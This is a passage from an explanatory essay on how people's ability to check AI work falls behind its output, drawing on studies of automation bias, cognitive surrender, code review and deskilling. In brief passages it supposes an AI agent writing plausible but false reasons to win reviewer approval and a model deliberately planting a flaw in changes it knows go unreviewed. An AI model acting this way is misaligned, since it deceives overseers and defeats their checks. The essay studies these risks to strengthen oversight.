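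These differences are easy to miss when an organisation says only that it keeps a "human in the loop". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for a stricter standard, because the human may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. Each problem needs a different remedy. More training might help Stein's office worker, but it would not help the recruiter or the airline.

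### What a reviewer needs from an AI agent

An AI agent usually gives its reviewer an account of what it did. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what this account must contain if the reviewer is to check the work and not merely approve it. Lumbroso distinguishes two uses of language. *Cybernetic* language gets someone to do something, as in "pass the salt". *Epistemic* language helps someone understand what is true, and the listener can check it.

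The danger is language that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. Suppose a coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. A reviewer can't tell from this report alone whether it is a true account or a way to avoid further questions. If the agent adds that the older version referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the reviewer can check that.

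Lumbroso describes three degrees to which a reason can be open to examination. A reason is *legible* if someone else can read it, *contestable* if it includes what would overturn it, and *verifiable* if someone can check it against what the agent does. The credit officer's system would give a legible reason if it reported that it recommends a loan because the applicant has a good income. The reason becomes contestable if the system adds that it would have recommended refusal had the income covered less than 1.5 times the repayments. The bank can then verify the reason by entering a lower income and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

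Lumbroso thinks every important decision should come with the condition that would have changed it. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content. A quick approval can still be real if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

Lumbroso's example of decisions without reasons comes from Virginia, where judges sentencing people for nonviolent crimes saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison if the person's risk score was low. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without writing down why, because the sentencing guidelines allowed either choice. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, which Lumbroso cites, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern was visible only across many cases, and the record of any single case did not have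 to include reasons that a third party could examine. As Lumbroso says, this does not prove that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, and people can also invent a justification after they have decided.

AI agents can do the same, which is the main difficulty with his proposal. An agent that has learned what its reviewers approve of could fill in a plausible reason and condition that had nothing to do with its choice. Lumbroso proposes a test to catch this. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the agent's record and predicts whether a particular change to the task would alter the choice. Someone then gives the same model the original task and the changed one, without showing it the record, and compares the two results with the prediction. If the record implies that only income matters but the recommendation changes with the applicant's postcode, either the record is missing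 something or the model is unstable.

Nobody has run this test yet, and the paper's successful examples come from Lumbroso's own projects. In one, AI agents built him a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know. He could verify that the app did what he wanted, but to judge how the agents had built it, he could only read and question their reasons. His records also show that the method easily goes wrong. When he audited ten of the conditions written in normal use, all ten stated the consequences of being wrong instead of what would change the decision. For example, "If this is wrong, the bank loses $40,000" may be true, but it doesn't help the officer find out whether there is an error.

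Better records also take time to read. An officer with four minutes for each file may be able to check one stated condition, which is better than rereading the whole application, but she will gain nothing if the bank responds by sending her twice as many files.

### How a better AI can leave more errors

The number of errors that get past reviewers depends on how much work the AI does as well as how well it does it. A simple formula shows the relationship:

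Uncorrected errors = N × e × (1 − c × d × k)

Here N is the number of outputs and e is the share that contain an error. Reviewers check a share c of the outputs, catch a share d of the errors in what they check, and get a share k of the errors they catch corrected in time. Multiplying c, d and k gives the share of all errors that people correct in time, and the rest get through.

The table applies the formula to an invented software team that uses an AI to write changes to its product. Between January and December the AI improves a great deal, and the team uses it for ten times as many changes.

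| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the AI writes in the month (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share with an error (e) | 10% | 3% |
| Share that people review (c) | 100% | 30% |
| Share of errors they catch in those changes (d) | 70% | 40% |
| Share of caught errors they fix before release (k) | 95% | 90% |
| Errors the AI makes | 10 | 30 |
| Errors people fix in time | 6.65 | 3.24 |
| Errors that reach customers | 3.35 | 26.8 |

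Customers receive eight times as many errors in December as before, even though the AI is more than three times as accurate and the share of changes that reach customers with an error has fallen from 3.35% to 2.7%. A manager who looked only at those two measures would miss the increase. The AI makes three times as many errors because its workload has grown faster than its accuracy, and the share of errors that gets past the reviewers has risen from 33.5% to 89.2%.

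Going back to January's standard of review would not solve the problem, because about 10 errors would still get through even if people reviewed all 1,000 changes as carefully as before. With December's level of review, the AI would need an error rate of less than 0.4% to bring the total back down to January's.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to a review agency. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%. The paper also notes that people are especially likely to miss rare errors, so improving the AI might reduce the share of errors they catch.

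Companies tend to publish only the first number in the formula. Minions, a system at the payments company Stripe, produces more than 1,300 code changes a week that go through human review, according to a news report cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how carefully people review the changes, how many errors they miss or whether they ever reject any.

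The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that reviewers pick changes at random. A team that reviews the riskiest 30% might catch most of the errors that matter. The formula also omits the benefits of using AI. The invented team gets 970 sound changes from the AI in December, compared with 90 in January. If its staff had written all 1,000 changes themselves, with a 5% error rate and the same level of review, about 45 errors would have reached customers instead of 27.

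A rising total therefore shows that checking has fallen behind, but it doesn't prove that using the AI was a mistake. Whether it was depends on what the team would have done without the AI and how many errors the team can tolerate. If the limit is five a month, the team is safely within it in January. By December, even though its AI has improved, the team has made a trust handoff in the checking sense.

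### Unnoticed errors and exposure to harm

People who cannot notice errors may also have made a trust handoff in Kokotajlo's exposure sense. If the December model deliberately put one dangerous flaw in a randomly chosen change, and reviewers were no better at spotting it than an ordinary error, the flaw would have an 89% chance of reaching customers. That chance could be even higher if the model knew which changes people reviewed.

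One sense can also apply without the other. In January the flaw would still get through about a third of the time. If one such flaw could destroy the company, the team is badly exposed even though it checks everything and very few ordinary errors escape. Conversely, a charity might have an AI write 10,000 thank-you letters that nobody has time to read. The charity is responsible for any embarrassing mistakes, but even a malicious AI would struggle to do serious harm with these letters.

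An AI can also do harm without hiding it. If it controls a chemical plant, it might open a valve in full view of operators who need ten minutes to close it. They could see exactly what was wrong and still be unable to correct it in time.

Making an AI more accurate reduces its ordinary mistakes but does not by itself reduce exposure. The 89% figure depends entirely on the reviewers, not on the model's error rate. A very accurate model might even increase exposure if its accuracy led people to check it less. A company should therefore ask separately how many accidental errors get through and what the worst thing is that could get through on purpose.

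### Hard cases

An airline passenger relies completely on the aircraft and its crew but cannot assess either or correct a mistake in flight. Even so, the passenger has not made a trust handoff in the checking sense, because the airline is responsible for the flight. Rosenberg quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who observed that people in a technological society have to take it on faith that specialists know what they are doing. Passengers can do this fairly comfortably because engineers, inspectors and regulators check on their behalf. If the airline let an AI plan its maintenance and none of its engineers could assess the plans, the airline would have made the handoff, and passengers would be at risk from a decision they had no part in.

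In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) imagined computers that drove cars far more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever a human overrode them. He argued that it might then be right to stop people from overriding the computers. The ability to correct an AI is therefore valuable only if the person using it would fix more errors than they caused.

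An accountant who relies on a calculator falls outside the definition, even though she signs a company's accounts, answers for them, and never checks the calculator's arithmetic. The definition concerns what people are able to check, and she could repeat any sum by hand or on another machine whenever she had reason to. Everyone also agrees on what the right answer is. Calculators make so few errors that almost none get through even if she never checks.

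Moor explained why this is reasonable. When there are clear standards for a right answer, a good record is usually enough to show that a computer is competent, and its reasons hardly matter. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, people need to examine the reasons because they can't agree on how many past answers were correct.

Comparing chatbots with calculators does little to reassure users. A calculator that added correctly yesterday will very probably do so today, but a chatbot may be wrong about tax law even if it was right about employment law. Technology and Society's *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* points out that a chatbot's fluent language makes it seem well informed even when the content is worthless, and that users need some knowledge of the subject to notice.

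The hardest case comes from mathematics, where in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of major open problems and a program called Lean verified them. Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that a long proof is correct before any of them understands it.

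Wiener warned that people might not understand a machine's work until long after it had finished. People can still evaluate a Lean proof despite that delay. Weizenbaum made a similar exception for Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. He wrote that, apart from programming errors, anyone who thought its result was wrong would be disagreeing with a mathematical theory, not with the machine. The checking sense therefore depends on whether people can evaluate an output, not on whether they fully understand how the AI produced it.

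But Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person who formalises it mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number, the proof becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number (100 is 1 plus 99). Lean would accept this proof, which would be valid but would prove nothing about primes.

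An expert still has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Lean makes the last check easy by listing the axioms a proof uses. Reading the theorem and definitions is usually far less work than following the whole proof, so a few experts may be able to keep up with an AI that writes much faster than they can.

*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields would still need human endorsement even if an AI could verify its own work perfectly. Someone would have to understand the content and accept responsibility for using it. For a Lean proof, that person has to understand what the theorem says but not every step of the proof. But nobody has written a formal statement of what makes a loan both sound and fair, so the credit officer has to judge whether the system is pursuing the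 right goal as well as whether it has reached it.

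## How this differs from automation bias and overreliance

When the credit officer signs a bad loan that the system recommended, she may not have read the file, or she may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Her manager can't tell which happened from her signature. Psychologists have long studied the first failure as automation bias and complacency. Trust handoff, in the sense that concerns checking, is mainly about the second. The term *overreliance* covers both, so people can easily treat them as one problem with one remedy.

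### Bias, complacency and overreliance

Automation bias, or following an automated cue without weighing contrary evidence, can cause two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong cue, as when a loan officer approves a loan the system recommended even though a payslip in the file contradicts the income on the form. They make an *omission error* when they fail to act because no cue prompted them. If a system that normally flags forged documents misses one, the officer may not check for forgery herself.

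*Complacency* is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working well. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as when a loan officer answers customers' calls while software processes loans on another screen.

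Researchers had mostly studied the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. Automation bias also affects teams, so a bank can't assume that a second signature will prevent it.

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the reason. A loan officer who approves a bad loan on the system's advice has overrelied on it whether she was biased, distracted or deceived by a convincing forgery.

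### Four kinds of reviewer

To find the cause, the bank needs to know whether the officer checks the recommendations and whether she can tell a wrong one from a right one when she does. This takes skill and enough time and information. The table shows the four combinations, assuming that she is responsible for the loans and that the errors are serious enough to matter.

| | She can tell when a recommendation is wrong | She cannot tell |
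|---|---|---|
| **She checks** | Neither problem | Trust handoff without automation bias |
| **She doesn't check** | Automation bias without a trust handoff | Both |

All four kinds of reviewer appear in the experiment in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), although the researchers didn't sort people this way. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while doing a data-science task that the company had used in hiring. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each person had 30 minutes and the same AI coding agent.

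The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. Without human guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, then uses working hours to predict who will leave. The model will look almost perfectly accurate but be useless for predicting who actually leaves.

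One senior data scientist had the skill to notice this but handed the work to three subagents, ignored their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. A designer trusted AI less than anyone else in the study and kept reading what the agent produced. Her distrust made her uncomfortable but no better at finding mistakes. She admitted that she "cannot really pick out issues", and graders gave her work 38% for validity.

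Another designer had both problems. He pasted in the instructions, sent one more message asking whether the result met the requirements, and submitted a complete notebook that he couldn't explain. A data scientist with neither problem fully understood his model and was one of only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the circular reasoning, but he finished only an eighth of the task.

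His slow progress fitted a pattern in which participants who directed the agent more closely tended to complete less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) and understand the result better (0.73). Of the 15 people who got as far as a trained model, 11 had the circular flaw in it. None of those 11 noticed, including four who counted as experts on the researchers' measure.

Ma and colleagues also state in their abstract that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who let the agent build the model averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered the work themselves, and they report no statistically significant result for this difference. A similar gap between people who understood their work well and people who didn't was not statistically significant.

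The study covered only 20 people from one company, using one agent on one task, so the researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They measured expertise by asking participants about their own experience and confidence. Participants had half an hour for an assignment that job applicants had several days to complete without AI. Some participants might have found the flaw with more time.

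Another part of the experiment suggests that poor checking isn't always caused by deference to an AI. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. More than half spotted most of the errors stated openly in the text, but nobody noticed that the results showed correlations close to zero while the interpretation explained what a negative correlation would mean. They had no AI recommendation to follow, so automation bias is an unlikely explanation. They may have been hurried or not known to compare the interpretation with the results.

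### What training can fix

A bank that finds its officers approving bad loans will probably think of training first. It might warn them about automation bias, show them examples of the AI system's mistakes and tell them to read each file before looking at its recommendation. This training aims to make officers check more, but it doesn't teach them how to recognise a bad loan.

The table uses invented figures to show how training affects each kind of reviewer. Each reviewer receives 100 wrong recommendations, and training raises the share they check to 90%.

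| Reviewer | Share she checks before training | Share of errors she spots when she checks | Errors she stops before training | Errors she stops after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could check but doesn't | 20% | 80% | 16 | 72 |
| Checks but cannot tell | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Has both problems | 20% | 10% | 2 | 9 |
| Has neither problem | 90% | 80% | 72 | 72 |

The training helps the reviewer who could already tell good loans from bad ones a lot, but it doesn't help the diligent reviewer who can't. The reviewer with both problems improves a little, but she spends far more time on files and still lets 91 errors through. Her manager might be reassured by her effort. She needs better information, more time, a narrower set of cases or a colleague who knows the subject.

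Even the improvement in the first row is optimistic. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that simple practice could not overcome complacency. Experience with AI agents may not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained defects that were silent rather than blatant. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. People who often gave AI multistep tasks did no better than people who rarely did, though a group this small could reveal only a fairly large difference.

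The bank also needs to know which kind of reviewer it has, and that can change. A reviewer who stops checking may gradually lose the skill to check, and training would then no longer solve the problem.

### Cognitive surrender

Experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, provide stronger evidence that people can be persuaded to check. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands a step to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They also treat cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors of omission and commission. In practice, surrender and automation bias overlap heavily, because a person who adopts a wrong answer without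 examining it has also made a commission error.

Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Many participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

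In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who asked it and got a wrong answer followed that answer about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice is mixed. In the second experiment, people given only 30 seconds per puzzle were less accurate, but when they consulted the chatbot they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no time limit did (72% and 75%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, they found that time pressure made people more likely to surrender to a wrong answer than to reject it and solve the puzzle.

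In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

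The results from this paid group can also be used to roughly separate unwillingness from inability. Its members solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot but only 45.5% when it was set to be wrong. The difference, about 19 percentage points, represents puzzles that people could apparently have solved, as with the reviewer who could check but doesn't. The roughly 36% of puzzles they got wrong even without the chatbot correspond to the reviewer who can't tell. This split is only an estimate because each person had just one puzzle without the chatbot.

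That distinction also raises a doubt about how the researchers measured surrender. They counted it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened 73% of the time when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But the wrong answer was the one that intuition tends to suggest. Someone might have worked out 10 cents for the bat-and-ball puzzle before getting the same answer from the chatbot, and the researchers would still have counted that as surrender.

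Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarised the work for managers, including the researchers' argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments can't establish such a general claim because they used short puzzles in a single session, with an older model (GPT-4o) that gave wrong answers far more often than people would tolerate in a product they relied on at work. The experiments also combined pay with feedback, so it's impossible to tell which helped.

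The feedback would be harder for a bank to copy. Participants found out within seconds whether they were right, but the officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. The bank could give her quick feedback on old loans whose outcomes it already knows, which would help if the system makes similar mistakes on new ones.

### How a flat average can hide lost corrections

An organisation might try to help its reviewers by giving them an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects human judgement. Sampura Research led the project, and the co-authors include one from Stanford and one from the UK AI Security Institute. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or a planned action was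 unsafe.

One group worked alone. A second had an assistant based on Anthropic's Sonnet model, which offered up to three answers with a short reason for each. A third had an assistant based on Google's Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high. For each question, the researchers combined three people's answers by vote.

People's average accuracy was similar with and without an assistant. They were right 62.5% of the time working alone, 61.7% with the Sonnet assistant and 64.5% with the Gemini one. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, people with the Sonnet assistant were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

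Converting the percentages into counts per 1,000 questions shows how the average stayed almost flat.

| | People alone are right | People with the Sonnet assistant are right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet gets right by itself (653) | 498 | 546 |
| Questions Sonnet gets wrong by itself (347) | 127 | 71 |
| All questions (1,000) | 625 | 617 |

With the assistant, people gained 48 right answers on questions that Sonnet could already answer and lost 56 on questions that it couldn't. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the number of answers on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell by 44%. For someone who wants people to correct the AI, the gains don't make up for this loss, because they only repeat what Sonnet would have said.

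A rising average can hide this loss. People with the Gemini assistant were more accurate overall than people working alone, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. When asked whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe, people working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while people with the two assistants recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. People with the assistants were more accurate on the safe plans, so the assistants seem to have made them more willing to approve plans.

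Some of the details suggest inability rather than automation bias. The Sonnet assistant listed its answers in random order and hid its confidence, so people didn't know which answer it favoured. On a lie-detection test, when its favourite was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have worked at least a third of the time. They can't have been deferring to a ranking they couldn't see. More likely, they found the wrong answer and its reason more convincing, or would have made the same mistake on their own.

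The comparison has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate rounds and couldn't show that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each assistant used a different model, so we can't tell whether the model or the style of help mattered more. The researchers compared people's answers with ones the models gave separately, not with the advice shown on screen. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web for those separate answers, but the assistants could not. People working alone never saw the AI's answer, so they weren't catching its errors as a reviewer would. The participants were paid online workers, not professionals who would have to answer for a mistake.

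The effects also varied widely by task. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, while the Sonnet assistant lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. An organisation can't assume its own reviewers would lose as many corrections as these people did. To find out, it has to look separately at the cases in which the AI is wrong.

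The researchers suggest that asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice might help those who could check the advice but don't. Reviewers who can't tell whether the advice is right might do better if they see evidence without the AI's verdict. The researchers cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they were given search results and evidence but no verdict.

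### Is a trust handoff just overreliance?

A reader could fairly ask whether "trust handoff" is only a new name for overreliance, since both lead people to accept wrong output. Researchers measure overreliance by giving reviewers some wrong answers and counting how many they accept, and they would probably demonstrate a handoff the same way.

Researchers judge overreliance one output at a time, and it occurs only when the output is wrong. A trust handoff, in the checking sense, is an ongoing relation between how much people rely on an AI, how much they can check and what they are responsible for, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong.

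Two hypothetical banks use the same scoring system, which happens to make no mistakes at either bank in March. Officers at the first have 24 minutes for each loan application and would have stopped most wrong recommendations. Officers at the second have four minutes and would have stopped none. Nobody at either bank overrelied on the system that month, because there was no wrong recommendation to accept. But the second bank had already made a trust handoff if it could not tolerate the mistakes the system usually makes. Counting overreliance would not reveal the problem until a bad loan had gone through and someone had recognised it as bad.

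Overreliance can also occur without a handoff. In the month when she checked carefully, the credit officer still accepted six wrong recommendations. If the bank can absorb six bad decisions a month, her checking is still adequate for the amount of work the system does.

Unlike overreliance, a trust handoff in the checking sense also depends on who is responsible. If the system's supplier took over the lending business and became responsible for every loan, an officer who stayed on only to give a second opinion could still overrely on the system. But neither she nor the bank would have made a trust handoff in this sense.

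The objection has more force against a wider definition of overreliance. Parasuraman and Riley equated it with misuse, a pattern of behaviour that can exist before an error. But misuse is something the operator does, and a trust handoff can happen to a loan officer whose behaviour stays the same. If her bank starts lending to biotechnology companies and the system scores those loans too, she may read every file as carefully as before and have no idea whether the scores are sensible. It would be odd to accuse her of misusing the system when the bank changed the work.

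The concept of a trust handoff doesn't identify a new psychological mechanism, and much of the evidence for it will come from experiments on automation bias and overreliance. Its practical advantage is that it leads managers to compare an officer's workload with what she can check. A manager who only counts the bad recommendations she accepted may decide to retrain her, when the comparison might show that nobody could do the job properly in four minutes. Managers can also make this comparison before doubling the number of applications, when there are no new mistakes to count.

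## Why the ability to check falls behind, and what keeps it up

Four things could make the credit officer worse at a job she used to do well, without anyone at the bank intending it. The number of applications may grow beyond what she has time to review. The system may take on loans that are harder for her to judge. She may get out of practice at assessing borrowers, and her newer colleagues may never learn how. And if the system rarely makes mistakes, the bank will have few chances to notice that she no longer catches them.

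The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described versions of these problems in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated a process because they thought its operators were unreliable, but left the operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate. The operators had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, and automation made both jobs harder.

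Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has spent years watching the controller may perform like a beginner again. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual, and he won't have a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

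Research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The operator may also have no basis for judging what he sees. The company installed the computer because it made better decisions than he did, so Bainbridge called asking him to check its decisions "an impossible task".

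Her examples came from settings where people may have only seconds to respond to a fault, whereas the credit officer has a file to review and no alarm going off. More recent evidence helps show which of the problems also arise when people review an AI's work.

### Output outgrows reviewers' time

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them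 had grown only 1.5 times.

The table applies the study's percentages to every 1,000 pull requests the company handled at the start.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed it | 890 | about 2,110 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | about 650 |
| No person reviewed it | 110 | about 990 |

People were doing more reviewing, but the number of changes that nobody looked at had risen about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment doubled. An approval without a comment can still be careful, so these figures don't show how many approvals were given without a real review. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, covering about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end.

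The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in that part of the code than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would probably have undone many changes that visibly broke the product.

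A steady revert rate is weaker evidence that checking kept up, because someone has to notice a flaw before reverting it. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 40 of them seriously flawed, and notices and reverts half of the flawed ones. Its revert rate is 2%. Later it makes 3,100 changes, 186 of them seriously flawed, and notices and reverts only a third of those. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of serious flaws left in the product has risen from 20 to 124. The study doesn't show that this happened, but He and colleagues warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses other defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

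In their results, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. This counts against the idea that reviewers simply gave up. They seem to have taken these changes seriously, and a queue seems to have built up as a result. The company chose the conditions that created the queue. It put no limit on developers' use of AI tools, and its target was based on the number of merged changes, not on how well anyone had read them.

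Academic publishing has less control over how many papers are submitted, because authors don't work for reviewers. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI will eventually both write and review papers.

### Judging can be harder than producing

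Checking a piece of work is often easier than doing it, as with a completed crossword or a proof in Lean. AI makes many kinds of work much easier to produce but doesn't make them easier to judge. It can also remove the clues that made judging quick. Kostakos notes that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This worked fairly well while good writing took effort. A reviewer who could once dismiss a sloppy manuscript in ten minutes may now have to work through the whole argument to find that it fails.

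Even experts with time to think can struggle to judge some kinds of AI output. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which agreement reached 68% on the judgements they were strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. More time might prevent the misreadings but wouldn't settle the disagreements about technique.

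Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

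AI does better at some of the research itself. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with 24 researchers, from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, at designing experiments. Each researcher first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field. At least two people attempted each task, and the best model beat the experts even when only the best human attempt counted. The two tests measure different skills, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI may soon run good experiments faster than anyone, human or AI, can judge which ones are worth running.

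That matters less where people can easily try something and see what happens. A research group that can't agree about two proposals may be able to test both in a week. The credit officer can't find out in a week whether a borrower will repay a five-year loan, so she depends much more on judging well in advance.

### Skills that fade or never form

Bainbridge thought that knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and she reported a concern that automation was "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

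The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Some clinics use AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

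The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to them, so differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reported that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors might have been as skilled as before but less attentive without the AI's prompts.

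A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026; Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

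| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a true fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have come to rely on it much. The less experienced doctors did improve with the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant gain once the AI was gone. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which makes that result less certain.

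Neither study is a strong test of Bainbridge's argument, because doctors using this kind of AI still steer the instrument and watch the screen, while the operators she described had stopped doing the work. The evidence that experts lose their skills by using AI is mixed, and the better-designed study found no loss.

There is clearer evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers work with a Python library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code themselves. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill reviewers need. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. But people who asked the AI to explain things did much better than people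 who had it write everything, so the damage depends on how learners use AI. The experiment covered one short task and can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

### Good performance hides the loss

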